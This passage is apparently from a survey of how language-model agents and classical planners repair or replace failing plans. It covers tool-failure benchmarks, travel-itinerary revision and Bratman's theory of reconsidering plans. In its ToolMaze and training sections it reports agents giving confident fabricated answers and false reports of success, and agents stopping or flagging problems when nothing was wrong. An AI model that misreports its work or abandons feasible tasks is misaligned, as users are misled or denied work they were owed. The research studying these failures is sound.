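The best method depended on the fault. When one step only needed new wording, local rewriting led to the correct answer in 90% of cases, compared with 86% for rewriting the whole plan. When a step was missing, the figures were 12.8% and 86%. A local rewrite had to keep the selected part's inputs and outputs, but a new step may need a result from elsewhere in the plan. Allowing the model to change those connections reduced the average accuracy of local rewriting from 54.5% to 18.7%, probably because the rest of the plan still relied on the old ones.

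A smaller test used 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no errors added by the researchers. Many had several connected faults, mostly wrong links between steps or mismatched inputs and outputs. GPT-5.4 gave the feedback in place of a person. Rewriting the whole plan produced one with the correct answer in 20 cases, while local rewriting did so in only one. Both methods failed on all four problems that required a chain of searches.

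Local rewriting was harder in this test because GPT-5.4 had to select the faulty part as well as describe the fix. The comparison is still a good reason to find out how far the damage extends before limiting a revision to one part of the plan. SHOPFixer can trace the damage through causal links, but these graphs record only which results pass between steps.

The models are old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from even earlier. When the researchers asked three models to write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini only five. Newer models may also be better at local fixes, but the study doesn't test this.

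When GPT-4o rewrote the whole plan, at least 97% of the steps outside the part that needed changing stayed the same for every type of fault. The model had the old plan in its context and reproduced most of it. In classical planning terms, this is closer to repair than to replanning from scratch, even though the model wrote out every step again.

This *anchoring* is useful when most of the old plan is sound, but if the plan rests on a mistake, the model may copy steps that no longer make sense. ReAct's loops and the web agents' repeated clicks may have a similar cause, since a model that has just read the same action several times may be more likely to write it again. The study of graph plans can't show how strong the effect is, because it never had the model write a new plan without reading any of the old one. A designer who wants a fresh plan can leave the old one out of the context and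 supply only the current state, the goal and any promises the agent must keep.

### Handing part of the work to other software

Classical software can detect failures more reliably than a language model if someone has specified what counts as success. *Recover* (2024) describes a robot system that uses rules to check whether it has achieved each subgoal. In the cases analysed, the rules caught every failure, while a language model doing the same job was right only about half the time. The analysis covered only cases in which Recover had already identified the failure, which makes the rules' perfect score less impressive. The comparison still shows that a language model can miss many failures that a simple rule would catch.

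A classical planner can also make the new plan after a language model identifies what went wrong. In *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024), a robot starts with an incomplete description of its actions and surroundings. After an error, a language model reads a text account of it and adds a missing precondition, object or property to the description. The planner then finds a plan that fits the corrected description. If the delivery robot slid on a wet floor, for example, the model could add "floor not wet" to the preconditions for driving, and the planner would look for a dry route. This partly addresses the qualification problem, but the robot must first encounter the error and still be able to continue afterward.

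Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, combine language models with fixed repair routines in a system called HALO. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and HALO turns it into PDDL. It then runs a classical planner and a program that checks the resulting plan. If the check fails, an *orchestrator* picks one of 21 helpers to make a change, and the planner and checker run again. Most of the helpers are language models with instructions for a particular kind of error, but five are ordinary routines that finish in milliseconds. The container problem from the beginning, where the correct plan is take, move, put, shows what they can do:

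| Routine | Faulty plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap arguments | Take, move to location 3, put down at 2 | Move to 2 instead of 3 |
| Reorder | Move, take, put | Swap the first two actions |
| Remove redundancy | Take, take, move, put | Drop the repeated action |
| Trim | Take, move, put, take | Stop once the container is at location 2 |
| Fill gaps | Take, put | Have a classical planner add the move |

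HALO's orchestrator is a small language model that Mangannavar and colleagues trained on sequences of repairs that had ended in a valid plan. Fixed rules handle three easy decisions, such as stopping when the plan is valid. They compared it with two larger models in the same role:

| Orchestrator | PlanBench | Natural Plan | Orchestration cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 94.9% | 88.8% | $0.004 |
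| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 51.5% | $0.18–0.22 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.8% | 91.7% | $0.06–0.08 |

PlanBench consists of classical planning problems, and Natural Plan covers calendars, meetings and trips. The results are good evidence that a small model can choose repairs with little compute. They don't show how much the five fixed routines contribute, because all three orchestrators had the same helpers. The routines may add little in this system, since a classical planner's plan should normally pass a check against the description the planner was given.

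A bigger concern is that the checker tests whether the final plan fits the final PDDL description, but several helpers can rewrite that description, including the goal. If a helper accidentally dropped the 10:00 deadline, a late delivery would pass. The helpers have instructions to preserve the user's constraints, but the checker has no access to the original request, so someone would need to compare the final description with it before relying on the plan.

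HALO's fixed routines come from *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners*, in which Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) set out to measure how close a language model's faulty plans were to working ones. They shifted the order of the actions, renamed objects consistently, and kept the parts that matched a correct reference plan. An agent in the middle of a task doesn't have a reference plan, and Armony and colleagues say their method isn't meant for repair.

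An updated version of the paper includes models run between June and September 2026. The simple changes rescued fewer of their plans than in the 2025 tests. These figures show the increase in the number of valid plans on the two sets of problems used in both years:

| Length of the shortest solution | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 27.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 actions | 17.7% | 6.1% |
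| 6 actions | 13.5% | 0% |
| 8 actions | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Armony and colleagues suggest that older models often adapted a plan for a similar problem, so changing the order of its steps or the names in it could make it work. Newer models seem to make different mistakes. On a set of satellite problems, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans could run from beginning to end, but only 39% reached the goal. A program that checked only preconditions would have passed most of the failed plans. The models had to write each plan in one go, so an agent that can test its steps might do better.

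Filling gaps with a classical planner always produced a valid plan in these tests, but often because the planner built the whole plan itself. Armony and colleagues found that about 60% of the plans had no opening section that made progress along the reference plan, so the planner had to start from the beginning.

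## How often language-model agents recover from failed steps

An agent that acts one step at a time can correct a bad plan as it goes, but only if it notices that a step has failed and responds sensibly. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with ToolMaze, a set of 400 simulated tasks such as finding the price of Apple shares in euros. Each task has one version without errors and four in which software tools fail at chosen points, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000 versions.

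| Error | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, passing | "Service temporarily unavailable", once | Retry |
| Visible, lasting | "Tool permanently removed" | Find another route, or stop if there is none |
| Hidden, passing | A price of −$50, once | Notice the bad value and retry |
| Hidden, lasting | A price of −$50 at every call | Notice the bad value, then find another route or stop |

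A hidden error has the format of a normal result, but common sense or simple logic should be enough to detect it. Examples include a confirmed booking with no booking number and a report on Tokyo's weather when the agent asked about Beijing.

The tasks also differ in how many routes lead to the goal. There are 100 of each type:

- **Single route:** a fixed sequence of five to seven tools.
- **Substitute tool:** another tool, or a few simpler ones, can do one of the steps.
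- **Substitute sequence:** two different sequences of tools can do the same part of the task.
- **Several choices:** a longer task, averaging 11 calls, with at least two places where the agent has alternatives.

When a task has several routes, the error affects whichever one the agent tries first, and the others keep working. The agent can't avoid the error by luck, but it can always get around it. In a single-route task, a lasting error makes the goal impossible, so the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem.

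### Success, recovery and cost

*Task success* is the share of all runs in which the agent does what the task requires, including stopping when it should. The *recovery rate* covers only runs in which the agent met the error, and is the share of those in which it retried, found another route or stopped, as appropriate. An agent can recover from the error and still fail the task for another reason.

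*Recovery cost* measures wasted tool calls, counted from the first bad response. If the agent completes the task, the cost of the run is

1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls made)

If the agent fails, the penalty is 1. If the best recovery takes four calls and the agent recovers in five, the penalty is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues average this cost over all runs and count a run as 0 if the agent never reached the faulty tool, so three runs with costs of 0.2, 1 and 0 average 0.4. Counting unreached errors as 0 can make a weak agent look efficient. With hidden lasting errors and an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded in 2.25% of runs at an average cost of 0.69, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 6% at 0.92. The Qwen model's average could be that low only because it never reached the faulty tool in at least 28% of its runs.

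### Noticing, retrying, rerouting and stopping

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools might fail. These are the average recovery rates with the warning:

| | Passing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Hidden | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Hiding the error lowered the agents' recovery rate by 37 percentage points on average. The drop was smaller for lasting errors, partly because the agents recovered from so few of them even when they could see them.

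The averages combine several skills. The results for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, make it easier to tell them apart. This table gives its task success with the warning, except that the runs without errors used the ordinary prompt:

| Type of task | No error | Visible, passing | Visible, lasting | Hidden, passing | Hidden, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | 86% | 80% | 21% | 8% | 12% |
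| Substitute tool | 78% | 82% | 70% | 51% | 48% |
| Substitute sequence | 79% | 80% | 35% | 27% | 16% |
| Several choices | 62% | 60% | 32% | 25% | 25% |

This model had little trouble retrying after visible, temporary errors, and did about as well with them as with no errors. Ordinary software can also handle much of the retrying. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's agent toolkit has a plugin that retries a failed tool call up to three times.

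Finding another route was harder, especially when the agent had to replace a whole sequence of tools, and stopping was harder still. When the error was visible and lasting and there was only one route, the model stopped correctly in 21% of runs with the warning and 6% without it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the warning raised this figure from 9% to 60%, so at least some of these failures came from the prompt's instructions.

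The single-route tasks show most clearly whether agents notice errors, because a retry fixes a temporary error whether it is visible or hidden. In these tasks, success fell from 80% when the error was visible to 8% when it was hidden. In tasks with a substitute tool, it fell only from 82% to 51%. A retry would have worked in those tasks too, so the two sets may also differ in some other way, such as how obvious the bad values are.

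In the warning, Zhu and colleagues told agents to expect failures, check whether results made sense, and stop and report if a required step was impossible. They also mentioned that other combinations of tools might work. They didn't use the warning on the error-free tasks, so their results don't show how often it would make an agent reject a good result or stop for no reason.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured false alarms in a separate test of six models. The agents treated something as a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool reported an error, 58.8% where it returned a wrong value in the right format, and 26.8% where nothing was wrong. Asking the agents to check every result didn't close the gap between the first two rates. Versions trained to reason at length noticed fewer problems than the ordinary versions and replanned more often, but didn't recover more often.

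An unnoticed error can also end up in the agent's answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident answer with invented content. This usually happened because the agent accepted bad data the first time it read them, not because it lost track after many retries.

### Larger and newer models

Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the six ToolMaze models with openly available weights, whose sizes are known. A tenfold increase in size went with 17.85 points more task success without errors, but only 4.88 points more recovery. They conclude that the ability to recover doesn't develop at the same rate as the ability to complete tasks.

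Six models from four developers are weak evidence for a claim about size. Qwen3.5-397B is about eleven times as large as Qwen3.5-35B, but its average completion rate over two sets of error-free runs was only 3.5 points higher. Much of the 17.85-point slope must therefore come from other differences between the models. It does seem that a model can be good at error-free tasks and poor at recovery, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no errors but about 6% when there were hidden errors and it had no warning.

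ToolMaze has other limits. Its simulated tools look up fixed answers. Agents have at most 25 steps, and the longest tasks need 15 calls even without errors, so an agent that recovers slowly may run out of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which ranked first and second overall, also generated the tasks. The instructions for creating hidden errors specified obvious ones, so realistic errors, such as a price that is wrong by 3%, could be harder to notice.

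In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) also replaced the models in the original test with newer ones, running two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models on 80 of the harder tasks with hidden errors. Even with a warning in the prompt, the models completed only 10.9% of these tasks, though with extended reasoning turned off.

Panthi and Abdelfattah then added a program that checks each tool result against rules learned from error-free runs. For example, a price must be positive, and the city in the answer must match the city in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a note that identifies the problem and lists tools that might help. Completion rose to 28.1%. The improvement disappeared when the note left out the list of tools, so these models needed help finding another way to proceed as well as detecting the error.

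The checker caught 79.6% of hidden errors in ToolMaze and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good results. In a set based on real incidents, it caught only 46% of the errors that its learned rules did not cover, so part of its success on ToolMaze came from the match between its rules and the benchmark's errors.

The most recent models do much better on simpler tasks. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. The agents had to read some files, create an issue (a record of a problem) and write a report. In one experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model succeeded in every recorded case where recovery was possible, including some where GitLab had made a change but the agent never received confirmation. However, the prompt supplied the exact text to write, and the surrounding software handled some of the recovery automatically.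 These results suggest that current models can recover from many faults when they know exactly what the finished work should look like. They don't show how well the same models would do on ToolMaze's hidden errors.

Gupta also found that advice can make recovery worse. Agents that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder to take another turn or a list of unfinished steps with advice. GPT-4o mini succeeded only with the neutral reminder in 20 matched pairs of runs, and only with the advice in 2. In all 20, the agent given advice hit a rate limit that would have cleared in one to five seconds, and it stopped instead of retrying. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have encouraged this, though Gupta couldn't isolate the cause. In an earlier experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, the advice led to 17 losses and no wins.

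### When conditions change partway through

In ToolMaze the tools fail, but the goal and the rest of the world stay the same. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 227 tasks in which something other than the tools changes after the agent has started. In one, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic whose opening hours change after the vehicle has left. The agent must find out about the change and plan a new delivery.

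The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.39% of tasks. It succeeded in 41.78% of the easy tasks, which need at most one correction, and 23.73% of the hard ones, where one problem can cause others. Models generally handled cases where resources moved elsewhere, but did badly when a failure spread or when a handover no longer lined up in time and place. These models date from the first half of 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

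Hui and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones and found three common mistakes:

- The agent kept following the old plan without checking the current state.
- It noticed a failure but misunderstood the cause, for instance by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault.
- It made a sensible change but never checked that the change had solved the whole problem.

Thirty of the tasks in STT-Arena became impossible, and the agent had to recognise this and tell the user. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 52.22% of runs, a higher success rate than on the solvable tasks. This differs from the pattern in ToolMaze's single-route tasks, possibly because agents in STT-Arena could talk to a simulated user.

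### Training agents to recover

Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of successful replanning from which they had removed blind retries and other poor steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Overall success rose from 10.57% to 27.17%. Success on impossible tasks rose from 10% to 64.44%. This gain accounts for about 43% of the overall improvement, though impossible tasks make up only 13% of the test.

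*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) defines an agent's *false continue rate* as the share of impossible tasks on which it keeps going. Training clearly lowered a similar measure. But a model could also lower it by giving up too readily, and the results don't separate premature stopping from other failures on solvable tasks.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained models specifically on tool failures. They inserted errors into records of tool use and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, which gave them more than 50,000 examples. When the trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a collection of about 55 and follows the recovery listed there. These are the recovery rates:

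| Model | Before training | Trained, without lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

False reports of success also became rarer. For Llama, they fell from 82% of failures to 19%.

The improvements are large, but GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agents may partly have learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 grades highly. The recovery rates Vuddanti and colleagues report for unfamiliar errors also match the main results in the table, so it is unclear how well the training carries over to new errors.

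A model's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed set of examples can become less useful. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead create new examples from the model's own failures during reinforcement learning. When the model makes a bad tool call, another model writes a realistic error message. The model being trained then makes several attempts to recover from that point, and the training rewards the better ones.

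With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 46.75% accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use, compared with 42.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that success without any errors rose by 1.75 points and success after an error rose by 5.7, so most of the benefit came from better recovery. In one file-handling task, the original model kept repeating invalid commands, while the trained model searched for the file before trying again. A version that used the same generic error message every time reached 44%, which suggests that both the extra practice and the specific messages helped.

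### When to stop checking and fixing

Many agents check their work, fix what seems wrong and check again, but they don't always stop when further effort looks pointless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged the results from a failing source useless but rarely stopped searching to give an answer, even after five such judgments in a row.

Continuing can also do harm, because a repair can break a plan that was already correct. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule for deciding whether to make another repair. It uses three probabilities:

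- *b*: the current plan is already valid.
- α: a repair fixes an invalid plan.
- β: a repair breaks a valid plan.

The expected change in the probability of having a valid plan is

(1 − *b*)α − *b*β

Let *b* be the probability that the current plan is good, α the chance that a repair fixes a bad plan, and β the chance that it breaks a good one. Another repair improves the odds of having a good plan only when *b* is less than α/(α + β). If repairs fix 30% of bad plans and break 10% of good ones, the threshold is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. An agent that is 60% sure of its plan should therefore make another repair, while one that is 90% sure should stop.

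To estimate *b*, the program runs a checker on the plan eight times and allows for how often the checker wrongly accepts or rejects plans. It estimates α and β from up to 300 earlier repairs with known results. Wu and colleagues also tested a more cautious method that doesn't need these estimates. It keeps the best plan so far unless a new one gets at least five more votes than that plan, out of eight.

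They tried both on maths word problems, where the "plan" is a worked solution. The stress settings used a mismatched prompt, and repairs there often did damage. The table gives the share of final solutions that were correct:

| Setting | No repair | Always five repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
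| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The stopping rule avoided most of the damage with Qwen, but its small advantage over making no repairs in the stress setting could be due to chance. The rule failed with Llama, whose checker barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the program's estimate of *b* was almost useless. The cautious method did much better there.

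In the table, five repairs helped in one setting and ruined most solutions in the others, so a fixed number of repairs is risky. The table doesn't show how often repair loops do harm in practice, because the models are small and old and the stress settings are artificial. The cautious method relies on being able to go back to an earlier version, which is easy with a maths solution but not always possible with actions in the outside world.

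## Repair and replanning compared on disrupted travel plans

Travel is convenient for comparing ways of revising a plan because a trip divides into flights, hotels and visits, and a program can check whether each one is still available. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (September 2026), Xiaofei Yuan and colleagues tested three methods on the same accepted itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable.

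### Three ways to revise the same trip

Yuan and colleagues took their trips from a test that Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TREK*. The hotels, flights and prices are invented but consistent with one another, so ordinary software can check an itinerary without a language model's judgement. A revision counted as a success only if it avoided everything unavailable and met all the original trip's requirements. These included the budget, realistic travel times and needs that follow from the type of traveller, such as facilities for children.

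The replanning method uses a language model only to list the request's requirements in a fixed format. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for an itinerary that meets these requirements, without using the old itinerary.

The repair method is IPyHOPPER, which works upwards from the smallest failed task. Additional software rebuilds the task tree from the accepted itinerary. This method doesn't use a language model.

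In the editing method, a language model reads the request, the old itinerary and the list of unavailable items, then adds, replaces or deletes items and leaves the rest unchanged. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced this kind of editing in *iTIMO* to undo a single change that had made a sightseeing itinerary less suitable. Yuan and colleagues adapted it to cancellations, so an editor designed for cancellations from the start might do better.

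To measure stability, each itinerary was divided into slots: the flight for each route, the hotel and hire car for each city, the city for each day, and the set of attractions for each day. *Preservation* is the share of the original slots whose contents stay the same. Edits were also counted, so replacing three of Tuesday's attractions is three edits but changes only one slot.

Like plan distance, preservation weights every part of the plan equally. It also ignores the time of day, so moving a museum visit from morning to afternoon doesn't count as a change, even if the traveller had arranged to meet someone there.

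### Success, preservation and cost

Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 375 had a valid revision. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that no plan could meet the request. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of them had a valid revision.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Slots kept | Success, several | Slots kept | Tokens per case (one / several) |
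|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 65.4% | 93.0% | 57.3% | 1,369 / 1,594 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 65.3% | 85.5% | 57.0% | 938 / 1,086 |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 65.4% | 84.0% | 57.1% | 999 / 1,173 |
| Repair, IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 92.7% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 0 / 0 |
| Editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 92.6% | 67.0% | 86.2% | 23,469 / 67,631 |
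| Editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.7% | 19,486 / 34,843 |
| Editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 92.0% | 67.0% | 86.4% | 24,205 / 39,182 |

With one disruption, the best replanner succeeded in 485 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484. With several disruptions, the replanner succeeded in eight more cases than IPyHOPPER, out of 200.

The success rates for one disruption count both finding a valid revision and recognising that none exists. With DeepSeek, replanning found 338 valid revisions and editing found 318, but replanning recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible requests, while editing recognised all of them. Perhaps DeepSeek sometimes left the required hotel out of its list of requirements, in which case Z3 would have found an itinerary that met the listed requirements but not all of the traveller's.

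When IPyHOPPER and the editing method succeeded, they nearly always made the fewest edits possible, only swapping or removing the unavailable items. Each disruption requires at least one edit, because the unavailable item has to go. On trips with one disruption, IPyHOPPER averaged exactly one edit, while the replanner averaged 6.6. On trips with several, IPyHOPPER repaired 137 with two disruptions and 41 with three, averaging 2.23 edits, which is exactly one per disruption. The editing method also averaged exactly one edit per disruption with all three models.

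Although the edits were small, making them with Gemini used about 17 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as replanning for one disruption, and about 42 times as many for several. Editing fixed 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. The two groups contained different itineraries, so the extra disruption may not be the only reason for the drop.

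IPyHOPPER typically took about two seconds, whether there was one disruption or several. But in 12 of the 200 harder cases it ran to its 300-second limit and failed. Those 12 cases account for more than half of its 22 failures and for 18 seconds of its 20-second average. A traveller waiting at an airport might therefore want a second method ready if the repair hasn't finished after, say, ten seconds.

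Starting from a valid itinerary seems to make the task much easier for a language model. When Qi and colleagues asked 15 agents to plan trips from scratch, the best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid itinerary for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. The editing method fixed between 73% and 85% of the solvable cases with one disruption. This comparison is rough because the trips and models differed. But the agents in the earlier test had the most trouble with needs the traveller hadn't stated, which an accepted itinerary already meets.

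### Why replanning changed so much more

The instability in the replanner's itineraries probably comes from the solver rather than the language models. The replanner kept between 65.3% and 65.4% of the slots with all three language models. The models only listed the requirements, and the same solver chose the flights and hotels each time. When the same three models edited the itinerary themselves, they kept about 92% of the slots.

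The solver changed so much because its constraints did not favor the hotel in the old itinerary over any other hotel that met the requirements. A fairer comparison would have it change as few slots as possible, much as Resa has a classical planner change as few actions as possible. IPyHOPPER's results suggest that this could remove most of the difference. IPyHOPPER found a valid itinerary one edit away from the original in 359 of the 375 solvable cases, so a replanner that searched for the smallest change could in principle find one too.

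The methods also had different search limits. The replanner checked up to 25 combinations of flights, hotels and other items. IPyHOPPER had 300 seconds and considered replacements only for the unavailable items, which helps explain why its repairs were so small. The editor had two rounds for one disruption and one more for each additional disruption. These limits may account for some of the differences in success. IPyHOPPER trailed the best replanner by eight cases, and it ran out of time in more than eight.

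Yuan and colleagues measured preservation only for successful revisions. This is sensible, because preserving the rest of an itinerary has little value if it still includes a cancelled flight. But it means that each method's average covers a different set of trips, so a method that failed on the hardest ones could look more stable than it was. They therefore compared Gemini's replanning with IPyHOPPER on only the trips that both had fixed, and the gap was almost unchanged. Average preservation was 64.7% for Gemini and 92.7% for IPyHOPPER on 346 trips with one disruption, and 57.3% and 86.8% on 167 trips with several.

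Every successful plan had to meet all of the traveller's requirements, so a lower preservation score doesn't mean that the replanner broke more of them. The extra changes would matter to someone who had paid a deposit on the old hotel or told a friend where to meet, but the test includes neither. The test also assumes that the trip hasn't started. A traveller who is already abroad has fewer options, because part of the itinerary has already happened.

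### Reopening only the parts that a change affects

Repair and replanning can also be combined by replanning only the parts of a trip that a change affects. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, with separate programs for scheduling visits, choosing flights and hotels within a budget, and packing. A language model interprets requests and explains the results, but it doesn't make the plans.

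After a change, the system reruns its planning steps and keeps the earlier decision for any step whose inputs haven't changed. If an attraction closes, the system replaces it with the most popular open attraction that fits the same time slot. If simulated prices give the trip less than a 90% chance of staying within its spending limit, the system reconsiders both the visits and the travel budget, since they draw on the same money, and then deals with packing.

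Dev and colleagues compared repair with replanning on 616 finished travel plans, which they disrupted by cutting the budget, shortening the trip, adding a traveller, adding a day of rain or closing an attraction. After an attraction closed, their system kept 81% of the itinerary when it repaired the plan, compared with 35% when it planned from scratch. After a budget cut or an added traveller, the two approaches gave identical plans.

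When an attraction closes, most of the schedule can stay fixed while the system fills one gap. A budget cut can affect almost every paid item. Once the system reopens both the visits and the spending, it faces the same decisions as when it plans from scratch, and because its planners are deterministic, repair and replanning then give the same answer. After a budget cut, packing changed in at most 9% of revisions with either approach.

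When the system plans from scratch, nothing favours the old schedule, as with Z3. But asking for stability didn't always help much. Dev and colleagues tried an option that chooses the plan most like the old one from those scoring within 0.05 of the best, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. It kept 68.0% of the previous plan, compared with 66.8% for planning from scratch, and lost slightly more quality. An exhaustive search for the most stable plan within the same margin kept only 69.7%, so little more stability was possible without a noticeably worse trip. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, every valid itinerary was equally good, so staying close to the old one didn't reduce quality.

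Rain was harder to deal with than this suggests. The revised trips had 1.9 fewer visits on average because few indoor attractions that matched the traveller's interests were open, a shortage that neither repair nor replanning would fix.

The size of these effects depends on the system's design and on synthetic prices, and the requests didn't come from real users. But the difference between local and general changes has a clear cause and should appear in other systems that work this way.

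### Asking a language model to rewrite the itinerary

In *TripTide*, Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) gave language models the itineraries for 1,000 disrupted trips and asked them to revise each one with as few changes as possible. Each trip had one disruption, which affected a single activity, a whole day or several days. Half the travellers were flexible, and half wanted changes only where the disruption made them necessary.

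The order score below compares the lists of places visited each day in the old and new itineraries. It is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list.

| Model and trip length | Change in the list of places | Revisions that dealt with the disruption | Revisions that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 3 days | 10.9% | 89.5% | 29.4% |
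| GPT-4o, 5 days | 1.9% | 81.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o, 7 days | 5.6% | 79.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 days | 56.3% | 97.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5 days | 28.5% | 82.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 7 days | 24.0% | 88.7% | 16.3% |

GPT-4o changed very little even when it rewrote whole itineraries. This is further evidence that a language model can keep a plan stable when it has the old version and a reason to stay close to it. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B changed far more when given the same instructions. Both models are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

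GPT-4o's low scores are partly misleading, though, because they include revisions that failed to deal with the disruption. An agent that returns the old itinerary unchanged gets a perfect score for stability. Most of the revisions also failed at least one check.

Three experts reviewed 100 of the revisions and found that some, especially of five-day trips, changed things that the disruption hadn't affected. Others fixed the immediate problem but didn't make the other changes that the fix required, for example by moving a departure earlier and leaving the later activities as they were. In one case, a garden tour at 18:00 was impossible because it would be dark, and the revision replaced it with a zoo visit at 19:30, when it would also be dark.

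*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a revised itinerary still meets the traveller's earlier requirements, regardless of how many bookings have changed. It tested 18 models in conversations where new requests and problems arrive one after another. When weather, traffic or a closure forced a change, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, chose correctly between writing a new itinerary, asking a question and reporting that no solution existed in 90% of its responses. But it scored only 0.60 out of 1 for meeting the new conditions and 0.77 for keeping to the old ones.

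Slot counts can miss a problem that these scores reveal. A revision could keep 13 of 14 slots but lose the one hotel that a traveller in a wheelchair can use. Chen and colleagues would count that as a broken requirement if the traveller's profile or an earlier message had mentioned the need for wheelchair access. Their test can miss changes that slot counts would catch, since an agent could replace every hotel on the trip and still score perfectly if the new ones met the same requirements.

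## Deciding whether to continue, repair, replan or stop

In the travel tests, every itinerary had already lost something, so each method had to respond. But an agent in the middle of a task must first decide whether to reopen the question of what to do. This step, called *reconsideration*, comes before any work on a new plan and can end with the agent keeping the old one.

### Why it pays to stop thinking about a plan

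In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons why people settle on plans in advance instead of deciding everything when the time comes. First, thinking takes time, which people often lack at the moment of acting. Second, plans help people coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can work out how to get to the airport, and their spouse can arrange to meet them.

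Both benefits disappear if the traveller keeps reopening the question, so Bratman argues that people should normally leave a settled plan alone, even when they learn something new. They have to reconsider if they learn that the plan is impossible, but not if they learn of a further reason to go ahead. The harder cases are in between. Suppose someone arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. They might prefer a concert if they thought it over, but it can still be reasonable to go in without doing so, because the benefit of switching may not justify the effort of deciding. Rethinking the plan may also mean checking other plans that depend on it.

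Nobody can weigh these tradeoffs every time, because weighing them also takes thought. People rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges a habit by its long-run results, including its effects on others. For example, if someone rarely cancels lunch, friends will go to more trouble to meet them.

Bratman adds that a person who clearly sees that changing the plan is worth the trouble should change it. Keeping it would be a kind of habit worship. Machines may be different, because a designer can choose whichever policy has the best results overall, even if it sometimes keeps the machine on a plan it would obviously do better to drop.

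### Filtering out most new options

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned these ideas into an outline for a program. When a new option comes up, a *compatibility filter* checks whether it fits the agent's existing plans. The agent considers options that fit and normally ignores those that don't. An *override* lets through conflicting options that look important enough, and the agent then compares them with the plan.

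They illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off with a replacement picture tube to fix a faulty screen, assuming that the old tube has burned out.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Turns it up, which saves much more than the thinking cost |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, but the small saving wasn't worth the time spent deciding |
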